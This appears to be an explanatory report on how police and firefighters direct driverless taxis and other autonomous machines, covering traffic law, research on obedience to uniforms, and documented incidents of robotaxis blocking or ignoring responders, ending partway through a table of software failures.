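# Emergency Responders' Authority over Driverless Vehicles and Other Autonomous Machines

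## Driverless vehicles at emergency scenes: the basic facts

Driverless vehicles are road vehicles that drive themselves with no human driver on board. The largest fleets are taxis, and in several American cities they are now common enough that responders (police officers, firefighters, paramedics and dispatchers) encounter them in their work. A fire crew on its way to a burning house might turn into a narrow street and find an empty car stopped across it with its hazard lights flashing. If the car had a driver, a firefighter could shout and the driver would reverse out of the way within seconds. Without one, the crew would lose time looking for a telephone number on the bodywork, trying the doors, or backing out and taking a longer route.

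At an emergency scene, firefighters are the only people who can physically handle a driverless car from outside. They can stand in its way, open an unlocked door, sit behind the wheel if the model has one, or call a tow truck. The car can steer, brake, accelerate and flash its lights, and many models also have speakers and microphones through which a person elsewhere can talk with people nearby. A passenger can reach any controls inside, but in a taxi these are usually just a button to end the trip and another to call the company. Often there is no passenger. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet and is the largest driverless taxi company in the United States, had no rider aboard for 47.9 per cent of the miles it drove in California in the third quarter of 2026, as Hubbard reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

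The fleet operator (called the "manufacturer" in Californian law) is the company that runs the vehicles and is responsible for them. Its remote staff can look through a car's cameras, speak to people around it and send it guidance. Unlike anyone at the scene, its engineers can change the behaviour of every car in the fleet, by updating the software or closing a district to the cars.

Regulators act before and after an incident, through permits, rules and penalties, and have no direct control over the car. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, said it had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with responders and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). Texas is introducing licences and compulsory emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens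 robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). California will fine a company if its vehicle blocks responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

### How the car drives, and why it stops

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in its standard J3016. The boundary that matters to responders is between Levels 3 and 4. Up to Level 3, a human must be on hand to drive or to take over when prompted. From Level 4, the system brings the vehicle to safety by itself when something goes wrong. Level 4 systems drive only within set limits of place, road type and weather. Today's driverless taxis are Level 4. A car whose owner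 has to watch the road is not driverless, even if software does all the steering.

The software works in four steps, which Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues describe in *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a survey of publicly documented incidents and current research. First, it uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to pick out and label the objects around the car. It then predicts where each moving object will go. Next, it plans a path that avoids collisions and follows the traffic rules. Finally, it steers, brakes and accelerates the car along that path. The cycle repeats many times a second. Some newer systems use a single trained network to do several of these steps.

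A police officer's order can get lost at any point in this chain. The software may detect a person in the road with a raised arm and correctly label them a pedestrian, but not treat the arm as an instruction. Even if it recognises the instruction, the planning step has to rank it above a green light or a solid white line. Human drivers use uniforms, gestures, flashing lights and eye contact to recognise and follow such orders. Tandon and colleagues argue that the usual design has no explicit place for these orders, and that such unusual scenes are poorly represented in the data on which companies train their systems. Their evidence comes from published research, press reports and public records, not the companies' code, so it applies more to the general design than to what a particular Waymo or Tesla can currently do.

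When the system cannot safely continue a trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. The trigger may be a mechanical failure, a sensor degraded by bad weather, or low confidence in what the software has detected or predicted. Typically the car slows, pulls over if it can, stops and switches on its hazard lights. A stopped car is unlikely to run into anything, so stopping is a sound response to a failed sensor on an ordinary street, where others can get around the car. On a street full of fire hoses, they cannot. Tandon and colleagues collect cases in which the stopped car became an obstruction, including one in which a driverless car reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin. In practice, the "risk" in the name covers a crash involving the car, but not the harm to a patient whose ambulance is delayed.

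### Help from a distance

A stopped car often gets moving again through remote assistance, in which a distant human gives the vehicle information or suggests a path, and the vehicle still drives itself. Suppose the car in the narrow street has stopped because a hose lies across the lane. The car sends its camera images to the company, a staff member reviews them and marks a route for reversing to the last junction, and the automated driving system follows that route, braking on its own if a firefighter steps behind the car.

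In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle over a network. To reverse a car out of an emergency scene, for example, that person would sit at a desk with a wheel and pedals and watch the street on a screen while driving.

What a responder can expect from a phone call depends on whether the company uses remote assistants or remote drivers. A remote assistant can propose that the car move, but the car's own software must still rate the move as safe. If the software has just stopped the car because its confidence was too low, it may keep rejecting every path. A remote driver can override the software but depends on a video link. If the link lags or drops while the car is moving, the driver cannot see the car's current surroundings.

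Remote assistance is routine. According to Hubbard, Waymo's remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 1,760 stops a day, four for every hundred rides, or one roughly every 200 miles. Most presumably had nothing to do with an emergency. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the load on remote staff seems to grow with the distance the fleet drives, whether or not anybody is on board. Emergency responders act within seconds, and Tandon and colleagues point out that having to go through the company's staff to reach the car causes delay and gives the people at the scene one more thing to coordinate.

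The crew depends on a responder interaction plan to learn whom to call or how to switch the car off. In this document, the fleet operator tells responders how to recognise, contact, disable and move its vehicles. American authorities also call it a "first responder interaction plan" or a "law enforcement interaction plan". *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Texas Department of Transportation, catalogued such plans and listed the regulatory standards for them in thirteen states and the European Union. Each company writes its own plan, so a plan helps only if somebody has read the right one before the emergency. A crew in Texas may already meet four models from two companies: Waymo's Jaguar I-PACE and Ojai, and Tesla's Model Y and Cybercab.

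### Five orders

Trefz and colleagues catalogue encounters that range from routine police stops to crash investigation and traffic and parking management. In nearly all of them, the responder needs the vehicle itself to follow one or more of five orders.

1. Stop. An officer wants a moving vehicle to pull over, or to halt short of a hose or a casualty.
2. Stay stopped. A vehicle that has halted must not set off again when the road ahead looks clear, because somebody may be kneeling beside it or cutting into it.
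3. Move. A vehicle in the way must clear the lane, the hydrant or the fire station door, if need be by reversing, mounting the kerb or passing a red light.
4. Keep away. Vehicles that have not yet arrived must stay out of an area, such as the streets around a gas leak or a gunman.
5. Hand over the controls. The responder, or a person whom the responder chooses, takes over the driving.

A driverless car that falls back on a minimal risk condition will at least stop. This fallback is a problem when the order is to move, because the system has stopped after finding no path it could rate as safe, and the way out may involve breaking a traffic rule that the software follows everywhere else. Staying stopped is also a separate order for a machine, whereas a human driver understands that the officer is coming back. In San Francisco in 2022, a driverless car that police had pulled over moved forward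 again once the officer walked away.

An order to keep away has to reach driverless cars that are still several streets from the scene, where they cannot detect a responder's gestures. Some cars also have no manual controls for a responder to take over. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi, has no steering wheel or pedals, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. A firefighter who climbs into one can take control only through some other device or through the company.

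### How many there are, and where

Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). It reportedly also wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The service reached 14 American cities at the start of September, when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Las Vegas followed two weeks later. Waymo had also scheduled commercial service in London for that month, but it still had no permit there in mid-September (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, 2026).

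Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes for each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, passes on a breakdown that Bloomberg put together at the beginning of September:

| Region | Waymo vehicles | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | more than 1,200 | more than 330 |
| Los Angeles | more than 900 | more than 120 |
| Phoenix | more than 500 | 350 |
| Austin | more than 300 | 150 |
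| Atlanta | more than 200 | more than 100 |
| Miami | more than 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | more than 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | more than 50 | 60 |
| Houston | more than 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | dozens | more than 60 |
| Denver | dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | dozens | 50 |

The numbered rows add up to at least 3,600, which fits the October total reasonably well. How often a fire crew will meet a driverless car depends on density as much as on fleet size. Los Angeles has about seven cars per square mile of service area, while Phoenix has between one and two.

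Tesla started later than Waymo but is growing faster, mostly in Texas. In early June 2026 the state's register listed 42 Tesla taxis and 577 Waymos, and only about 20 of the Teslas were running without a human supervisor (刘, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, 2026). By 17 November it listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos (IT之家, *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半*, 2026).

Many registered driverless cars may not be carrying passengers. Hale found in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) that riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs Tesla had registered in the state by late November. Riders' sightings are a rough measure and will miss some cars. Kothari puts Tesla's total at 10 million autonomous miles, which may include supervised driving, and Waymo's at more than 200 million. Other companies also run driverless taxis, including Amazon's Zoox in the United States and Baidu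 and Pony.ai in China.

At the beginning of December the Cybercab was operating in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on the 10th. In mid-November it made up just over half of Tesla's registered fleet in Texas, and on 26 November Tesla registered another 285, a one-day record according to Hale. If Tesla puts those cars into service, responders there will meet more vehicles that they cannot move by getting in and driving.

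## How responders direct human drivers

Responders rarely need to move a car themselves when it has a driver. A police officer holds up a hand or points to a gap, and the driver stops or moves into it. Ignoring the officer is an offence, but few drivers have read the law that makes it one. Most obey out of habit and because the officer looks like someone they should obey.

### The legal duty

In the United States, each state writes its own traffic law. Many have borrowed from the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model text that has no force until a legislature enacts it. The foreword to the *Uniform Vehicle Code and Model Traffic Ordinance* (1968), from the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Laws and Ordinances (NCUTLO), calls it a "specimen set of motor vehicle laws". The last edition dates from 2000, and the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (NCUTCD, 2021) has reproduced its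 driving rules as a base for later updates. Many other countries have joined the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, though the United States has not. Its members agree to keep their rules of the road in line with a common set.

Under the 2000 model code, as NCUTCD reproduces it, nobody may wilfully disobey a lawful order from a police officer who has authority over traffic. A driver does not break this rule by missing or honestly misreading a signal, or by disobeying an order the officer had no power to give. Section 2800 of the California Vehicle Code also requires the officer to be in uniform and carrying out duties under that code. It covers any "order, signal, or direction", so it applies to hand signals as well as spoken orders.

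An officer's direction also outranks the traffic lights. Under the model code, drivers must obey signs, lights and road markings unless a police officer directs otherwise. Section 21462 of California's Vehicle Code has the same exception for police and traffic officers, and others for avoiding a collision and for other emergencies. Under the Vienna Convention, traffic lights prevail over priority signs, signs and lights prevail over the general rules, and an authorised official's instructions prevail over everything else. The convention lets countries exempt an ambulance driver with the siren on from every rule of the road except the duty to obey that official.

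Local law can be more explicit about emergencies. Under *Chapter 10.08* of one Californian city's code, police normally direct traffic in conformance with the traffic laws, but in a fire or other emergency they may direct it "as conditions may require", whatever those laws provide. The provision dates from 1938. A driver whom an officer waves through a red light therefore commits no offence by going, and may commit one by staying. The driver must still use some judgement, because the model code forbids starting a stopped vehicle until it can move with reasonable safety, and the duty of care towards pedestrians applies regardless of the other rules.

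Responders use sirens to direct everyone within earshot. Under the model code, a driver must move at once to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any junction, then stop and stay there until the emergency vehicle has passed. Section 21806 of the California Vehicle Code requires much the same when an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren sounding and a red lamp visible from 1,000 feet. The Vienna Convention requires road users to leave room for the vehicle to pass and to stop if necessary, but doesn't specify how they should make room. The American rule would be easier to program, but on a crowded street the free space may not be at the right-hand edge. An officer can override either rule. Emergency drivers have duties too, and the California Highway Patrol warns its officers that they can face civil and criminal liability if they drive without due regard for others.

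Other duties apply without anyone giving a signal. The 1968 model code bars ordinary drivers from following within 500 feet of a fire engine on a call, and from driving into or parking in the block where it has stopped. It also forbids them to drive over an unprotected fire hose without the commanding fire official's consent. The block rule amounts to an order to keep away that takes effect as soon as the engine stops, and a driver coming round the corner has to infer it from seeing the engine.

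Penalties for disobeying responders vary. In California, disobeying a police officer is a misdemeanour punishable by up to six months in county jail, while ignoring a school crossing guard is only an infraction under section 2815 of the Vehicle Code. In the Illinois Statutes, *Obedience to police officers* makes disobeying police, firefighters or crossing guards a petty offence with a mandatory $150 fine. Under a 2010 text from the Florida Senate, disobeying police or fire officials is a second-degree misdemeanour. The Vienna Convention leaves penalties to each country. Running from the police carries far heavier penalties, and California's 2007 provisions on *Lawful Orders And Inspections* allowed up to ten years in prison for the worst cases.

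### Who may direct traffic, and who decides at a scene

In 1968 the model code's duty to obey covered only police officers. By 2000 it also covered firefighters, flaggers at road works and uniformed adult crossing guards, if the law gave them authority over traffic. It does not list paramedics. An ambulance crew can clear a path with its siren, but a paramedic who steps into the road to direct traffic needs authority from some other law.

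The exception for traffic lights still mentions only police officers, even though the list has grown. A driver who goes through a red light at a firefighter's direction therefore obeys one section of the model code but may break another. No sensible court would punish that driver, but an engineer who turned both sections into software rules would have to decide which one prevails.

States have added people of their own, and they differ on how a driver is supposed to recognise them:

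- In California, section 21100.3 covers anyone whom a local authority has appointed to regulate traffic, as long as that person wears an official insignia. At road works, section 21367 makes it unlawful to disobey whoever is controlling the traffic.
- Under the North Carolina General Statutes, an appointed traffic-control officer needs a distinguishing uniform or jacket, an authorisation card and at least three hours of training.
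- The Pennsylvania Statutes, under *Obedience to authorized persons directing traffic*, extend the duty to any "appropriately attired person" with authority to direct traffic, including a funeral director's staff during a funeral.
- Under the Code of Virginia, drivers must obey a flagger who controls traffic by hand signals or through an automated device.

West Valley City, Utah, defines "controlling traffic" as actions that people would reasonably understand as directing traffic, such as hand signals, spoken orders, signs or flares. This definition suits human drivers, who can recognise a flagger on sight, but it gives programmers no list of shapes or colours to work from.

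Several agencies often work at one scene, and a driver cannot tell which of them decided on the directions an officer gives. American responders determine who is in charge through the Incident Command System, which Californian fire agencies developed after the wildfires of 1970 and agencies now use across the country. The first responder to arrive takes command, and a more senior or better qualified officer may take over later, after a briefing. Either one incident commander sets the objectives for the whole scene, or the commanders of several agencies agree on a single set, which is known as unified command. Each responder reports to one supervisor. At a house fire, for example, a fire chief may decide to close a street, and police officers at each end will turn traffic away.

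This scheme organises the agencies and does not replace traffic law. Under the model code, a police officer at the scene of an accident may have vehicles moved to open lanes, and everybody there, including firefighters, paramedics and tow truck operators, must obey the officer's lawful orders. A fire chief in charge of a rescue can therefore still be formally subject to a patrol officer's order about the lanes. In February 2014, a highway patrol officer in Chula Vista, California, handcuffed a firefighter in a dispute over moving a fire engine at a crash. Motorists can usually avoid such disputes by obeying whoever is standing in front of them, but a fleet operator has no such simple rule to follow when a fire captain and a police dispatcher give it different instructions.

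### Why drivers comply

Nearly everybody stops for an officer's raised hand, and a $150 fine cannot explain why. Drivers respond to the whole scene: a uniform, a patrol car with its lights on, and a person standing where pedestrians do not normally stand. Without these cues, a raised arm at the kerb would look like somebody hailing a taxi. The officer's voice adds urgency, and eye contact shows which driver in a queue the order is for.

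*The Social Power of a Uniform* (1974), by the psychologist Leonard Bickman, reports two field experiments that isolated the effect of clothing on obedience. In the first, experimenters dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped 153 pedestrians in Brooklyn. They told each person to pick up a paper bag, give a stranger a dime for a parking meter, or move away from a bus stop. When the order was to give the dime, 89 per cent obeyed the guard, 57 per cent the milkman and 33 per cent the civilian. In the second experiment, 48 pedestrians were told to give the dime, and the person giving the order either stayed to watch or walked away. Obedience to the guard did not depend on whether the guard stayed. Bickman concluded that people probably obeyed because they believed the guard had a right to give orders, not out of fear.

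The data do not fully support that conclusion. The first experiment had only about 17 people for each of its nine combinations of clothing and order. A pedestrian may also still feel vaguely afraid of a guard who has already turned the corner, and giving away a dime is a much smaller matter than driving through a red light. In Bickman's questionnaires, students did not rate the guard as more powerful or more legitimate than the other two. People may respond to a uniform more than they realise, so asking drivers why they obey might miss part of the answer.

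Tom Tyler, another psychologist, did ask people, but about laws rather than direct orders. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler's team interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. The team asked how often they broke six everyday laws, including those on speeding, parking and drunk driving, how likely they thought they were to get caught, and whether they felt the police and courts deserved obedience. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less, even after Tyler allowed for the punishment they expected. Fear of punishment was only weakly linked to behaviour, while personal morality was more strongly linked to it than legitimacy was. People who felt officials had treated them fairly were more likely to see those officials as legitimate, even when the outcome went against them.

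Tyler's survey relied on respondents' descriptions of their own behaviour, and it cannot prove that belief in the police causes obedience. It also measures whether people think the police have a right to give orders, not whether they actually have that right. Still, both lines of research suggest that most drivers would obey a uniformed officer even if they were unlikely to be fined. A driverless car gives way to an officer's signal only if engineers wrote a rule for this or trained the software to do it.

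### One order, step by step

Suppose a van has overturned just past a junction and blocks the right-hand half of the road. The traffic light is red. A police officer in the junction looks at the first driver in the queue, points at her car and sweeps an arm towards the left-hand lane. Oncoming traffic normally uses that lane, but a second officer has closed it further up. The driver's response takes a few seconds and has seven steps.

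1. Notice. She picks out the officer and the moving arm from the cones, bystanders and flashing lights.
2. Recognise the authority. From the uniform, the patrol car and the officer's position in the junction, she concludes that this person may direct traffic.
3. Understand. She works out that the signal is for her, that it means "go", and that it means the left-hand lane. She has little formal guidance. The Vienna Convention recommends three standard gestures to lawmakers (an arm raised upright, arms stretched out sideways and a swinging red light), and all three mean "stop". The overturned van is what makes sense of the wave.
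4. Judge feasibility. She checks that the lane is empty, that her car will fit past the van and that nobody is on foot there. If a lorry were coming towards her, she would wait, whatever the officer wanted.
5. Comply. She crosses the red light and the centre line, slowly, watching the officer in case the signal changes.
6. Confirm. A nod, or the car creeping forward, lets the officer know that she has understood. If she hesitates or turns the wrong way, the officer makes a bigger gesture or shouts, and she tries again.
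7. Answer for refusal. If she stays put, the officer can walk to her window and ask why. She may have a good reason, such as a lorry that the officer has not seen. If she has none, the officer can give her a ticket or arrest her.

A driverless car can do some of this well. Its sensors may detect the officer before a human would, it can measure the gap beside the van more precisely, and it is mechanically able to cross a centre line. Recognising authority and understanding the gesture are harder, although some driverless taxis now respond to police gestures. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the software should separately estimate its confidence in what a gesture means and its confidence that the person making it is entitled to do so, since interpreting a wave confidently is not much use if a bystander made it. Even a car with excellent sensors can misjudge what is feasible if its software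 will not plan a path across the centre line.

When a car has nobody on board, no one inside can acknowledge an officer's signal, and the officer has no one at the scene to question or ticket if the car does not obey. A stationary car looks much the same from outside whether its software has failed to detect the officer, misread the gesture, classified the lane as unsafe or requested help from a remote assistant. The officer therefore cannot tell whether to repeat the gesture, clear the lane or look for a telephone number. The model code defines a driver as a person who drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle, and an empty taxi has no such person inside. Some laws, however, assign responsibility without identifying the driver. When an officer sees certain violations but cannot identify the driver, the Delaware Code, under *Obedience to authorized persons directing traffic*, presumes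 that the registered owner was responsible unless the owner can show otherwise. For a company vehicle, the same presumption applies to whoever company records list as driving it. A rule like that can lead to a company being fined later, but it does not help the officer move the car out of the junction.

### Where the human system fails

Human drivers also sometimes block or ignore responders. There seems to be no national count of how often this happens, so nobody can say with confidence how much better or worse a driverless fleet is. Lawmakers evidently expected some disobedience, because they made it an offence.

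Many failures start with a misread gesture. A driver may respond to a wave meant for the next lane, or two drivers at opposite corners may both think the wave is for them. Even the standard signals require drivers to use judgment. Under the Vienna Convention, a raised arm means "stop" for everyone except drivers who can no longer stop safely, and at a junction it does not require drivers already inside to stop. Each driver has to decide quickly whether an exception applies. In rain or darkness some will decide wrongly, and the officer has to correct them with a shout or a torch.

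Other drivers understand that they should make way but freeze. At a red light with an ambulance behind them, they may stay where they are because the only free space is beyond the stop line. The model code gives them some reason to hesitate, since its siren rule requires them to stop clear of the junction and its exception to the red light depends on a police officer's direction. Some drivers brake in the middle of the lane, which is roughly what a driverless car does when it tries to reach a minimal risk condition. But a startled driver will generally move if a firefighter bangs on the window and points.

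Refusal is harder to deal with. A driver may refuse because they are drunk, furious at the delay or on the run, and the officer then has to resort to blocking the car, arresting the driver or having the car towed. A driver who is deaf or does not speak the officer's language may seem to be refusing when they have not understood the order.

Impostors can exploit drivers' readiness to trust a uniform. Bickman's guard was an impostor, and nearly everyone still gave the dime. In April 2020 a gunman in Nova Scotia killed 22 people over two days, driving a replica police car for part of that time. North Carolina's authorisation card offers little protection on the road, because no driver can read it through a windscreen while approaching a junction. In Delaware, a driver whom the police signal to stop has a defence for continuing, at or below the speed limit, to a safe place or at night to a well-lit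 one. The provision does not mention impostors, but it gives a driver who doubts that the car behind belongs to the police a lawful way to delay stopping. A driver being waved across a red light has no time for that and must decide from the officer's appearance alone.

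## What has happened when responders could not direct a vehicle

The documented failures fall into five kinds: vehicles have driven into active emergency scenes, blocked responders' routes or stations, failed to follow orders, pulled away during police stops, and stalled in large numbers at once. Most involve Waymo or Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that suspended its driverless service in October 2023.

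### Driving into an active scene

On 20 June 2026 a Zoox taxi drove into a fire scene obscured by smoke. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire Scene* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Zoox recalled its whole fleet soon afterwards. In October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, reversed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. A battalion chief later told councillors that this had compromised firefighters' tactics and safety, according to The Austin Chronicle. A car on a hose can cut off the water to a crew inside a building.

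*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen, lists earlier robotaxi failures, including cars that dragged fallen power lines and barrier tape down a street. In Atlanta, a Waymo with a passenger on board drove past emergency vehicles into a crime scene, according to someone who tracks such cases and spoke to CBS News. That account is weaker evidence than an official's testimony.

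There may be no officer free to wave cars away at the edge of a scene like these. A human driver is expected to treat smoke, tape or a hose as an order to keep out.

### Blocking a route or a station

The first substantial count came from San Francisco, where emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of interference by driverless taxis. The fire department's tally later rose to 74. Koopman and Widen note that none was definitively shown to have harmed anyone, though each risked delaying a crew or distracted it from the emergency. Eleven of the 74 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the most frequent emergency calls in the country. Driverless taxis there would have met more fire engines, which could explain the number of cases even if they drove no worse than elsewhere.

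In the most disputed case, from 14 August 2023, the fire department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a critically injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise replied that one car had left as soon as its light turned green, and that other traffic, including another ambulance, had passed the second. Nobody has publicly established how long the delay was or shown that the patient would have survived without it.

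Driverless cars have also obstructed fire stations. *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2023) reports that Austin's fire officials pressed Cruise to keep its cars clear of their stations after hearing that one had parked in front of a San Francisco firehouse. The problem has apparently returned. According to AI Directory's summary of an April 2026 WIRED report, the head of San Francisco's fire department told federal officials that Waymos were frequently blocking station exits. Officials there spoke of "backsliding" after earlier improvements.

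Fire crews go around a stopped car when they can. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department described engines ending up "nose to nose" with a Waymo that had detected the siren and stopped. A human driver would have had to move out of the way before stopping.

The best-known blockage happened in Austin on 1 March 2026, after a shooting on West Sixth Street that left four people dead, including the gunman, and 15 injured. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route. A police officer reached the car, got in and drove it into a parking garage within a minute and a half, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The ambulance service said the incident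 had no significant effect on patient care.

Waymo confirmed that its car had blocked the ambulance. In its first public statement, the company thanked responders and promised "continuous learning". It sent nobody to a council meeting about the incident in April, but told The Austin Chronicle that it had already given officials a confidential account, including lessons learned and planned changes to its emergency procedures.

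On 28 May 2026, a gas explosion in the Oak Cliff district of Dallas killed three people and started a fire that eventually needed more than 100 firefighters. On the way to the fire, Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda found an empty Waymo sideways across a street and had to deal with both the car and the company's remote assistant. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes body camera footage of Banda repeatedly telling the car to "go forward" and reaching in to grab the steering wheel.

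The car then connected to a remote assistant, who asked Banda to wait. More than 30 seconds later, the assistant said the system seemed to have a problem. Banda offered to move the car himself, and the assistant first asked for his agency and badge number. Waymo then unlocked the car remotely, Audacy reported, and Banda drove it out of the way. The exchange took about three and a half minutes.

Waymo disputed that the street was blocked. It said the car was making a three-point turn to leave the area and had paused for passing traffic when the officer approached, and that other vehicles continued to get by. FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* describes the car as "partially blocking" the route, which may reconcile the two accounts, because a gap wide enough for a car can be too narrow for a fire engine. KERA News does not report that any engine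 had to wait. Even by Waymo's account, the car stayed put for over three minutes after an officer told it to move.

Smaller machines can also block responders. Tandon and colleagues, citing a local television report, describe a food delivery robot that faltered while crossing a road in Hollywood in September 2025 and blocked a fire engine. The robot had no driver's seat, so nobody could have driven it away as the officers did in Austin and Dallas. A firefighter could presumably have pushed it aside, but would have had to get down from the engine to do so.

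### Ignoring an order and leaving a police stop

The car on Nueces Street drew most of the attention, but a second blockage that night probably lasted longer. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh Streets, and four or five Waymos were backed up at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances queuing behind them. For several minutes, while the traffic light went through several cycles, police officers and firefighters used hand signals to direct the cars south. The cars moved only after responders reached Waymo's remote assistance. The Austin Chronicle reports that city officials were referring to the first blockage when they told the April meeting that patient care had not suffered.

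Austin police lieutenant William White told the same meeting that since July 2023 officers had noticed driverless cars struggling with people directing traffic. By law, an officer's directions take priority over traffic signals, but White said the cars complied more with the signals.

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers used their patrol cars to block a Waymo robotaxi on the northbound I-280 near San Francisco. They had closed lanes to clear debris and were holding traffic behind their cars, a routine procedure called a traffic break. The Waymo approached the stopped line, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. Several officers manoeuvred to shut it in, one of them swerving into the gap, and it moved back into the queue. The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, according to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried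 To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, who reports no citation and no reply from the company. The officers succeeded because they had several cars in position, and one officer on foot would have had a harder time.

Cases of a car moving off during a police stop are rarer. The San Francisco car that did so in 2022 had been driving at night without headlights, and it soon stopped again with its hazard lights on. Cruise said afterwards that the car was pulling over at a safer spot, as designed. To the officer, it would have looked much like a driver trying to leave. A witness at a 2024 California legislative hearing described a car that "drove away from police officers during a vehicle stop", possibly the same incident.

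### Many vehicles stalling at once

In August 2023 about ten Cruise taxis stopped together in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood of narrow streets, and blocked the traffic lanes. Koopman and Widen discuss what is apparently the same incident, and say it was attributed to a concert elsewhere in the city that had overloaded the mobile phone network. They asked what would happen if an earthquake or a power cut knocked out communications or traffic lights.

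On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reported to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo attributed the stops mainly to a surge in requests to remote assistants, whom the cars sometimes consult before crossing a junction where the traffic lights are out. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

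Some later accounts give the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled taxis, almost twice as many as were in the area.

The city's own account is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency management departments. It identifies 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a fifth mentioned emergency services. Fire department dispatch records contain three cases in which a Waymo impeded a crew:

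- At the substation itself, which the first crew reached at 2:20 p.m., firefighters had to leave their normal duties and move a Waymo so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on its way to Natoma and 7th Streets. Staff asked the company to move the car at 5:28 and were still asking when help would arrive at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
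- At a fire off Grant Avenue, the first engine arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked a second unit. A dispatcher who called at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. Meanwhile, at 5:46, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine on Grant, as Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) relates.

SFMTA found at least four incidents in its records in which responders had to move cars themselves, and it thinks the true number is higher. Waymo knew of two. Waymo's crews and tow trucks retrieved about 60 more cars, some of which were parked out of the way of traffic.

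Waymo (2025) at first blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. In its January filing, it argued that the event raised no safety issue that the commission's new rules needed to address. At a hearing in March, its representatives apologised, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" and described software and staffing changes. They also said the company's cars had crossed 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights without incident. According to SFCTA, they would not say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

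The power cut would have strained the emergency services even without the stranded driverless cars. Emergency calls were about 40 per cent above average that day, and SFMTA says the large majority were unrelated to driverless cars. The agency also says it cannot fully separate the effects of the outage from those of the stranded cars. The 40-minute ambulance delay is the firmest evidence of harm to the emergency response, because dispatch records link it to one car.

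Heavy traffic, like a blackout, can strand a fleet. On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt. An officer who can get into a stalled car can drive it away if the battery has charge, but one with a flat battery needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic.

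### Where the software goes wrong

In a June 2026 survey, Tandon and colleagues try to trace such failures to parts of the driving system. They gather eleven entries from news reports, city documents and a hearing of the California State Assembly's transportation committee. They sort the entries by whether the weakness was in perception (detecting and recognising what is there), planning (choosing what to do) or control (carrying it out).

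| Year | What happened | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A car moved off during a police stop in San Francisco | Control |
| 2023 | Taxis repeatedly stopped in San Francisco traffic lanes, blocking cars and public transport | Control, planning |
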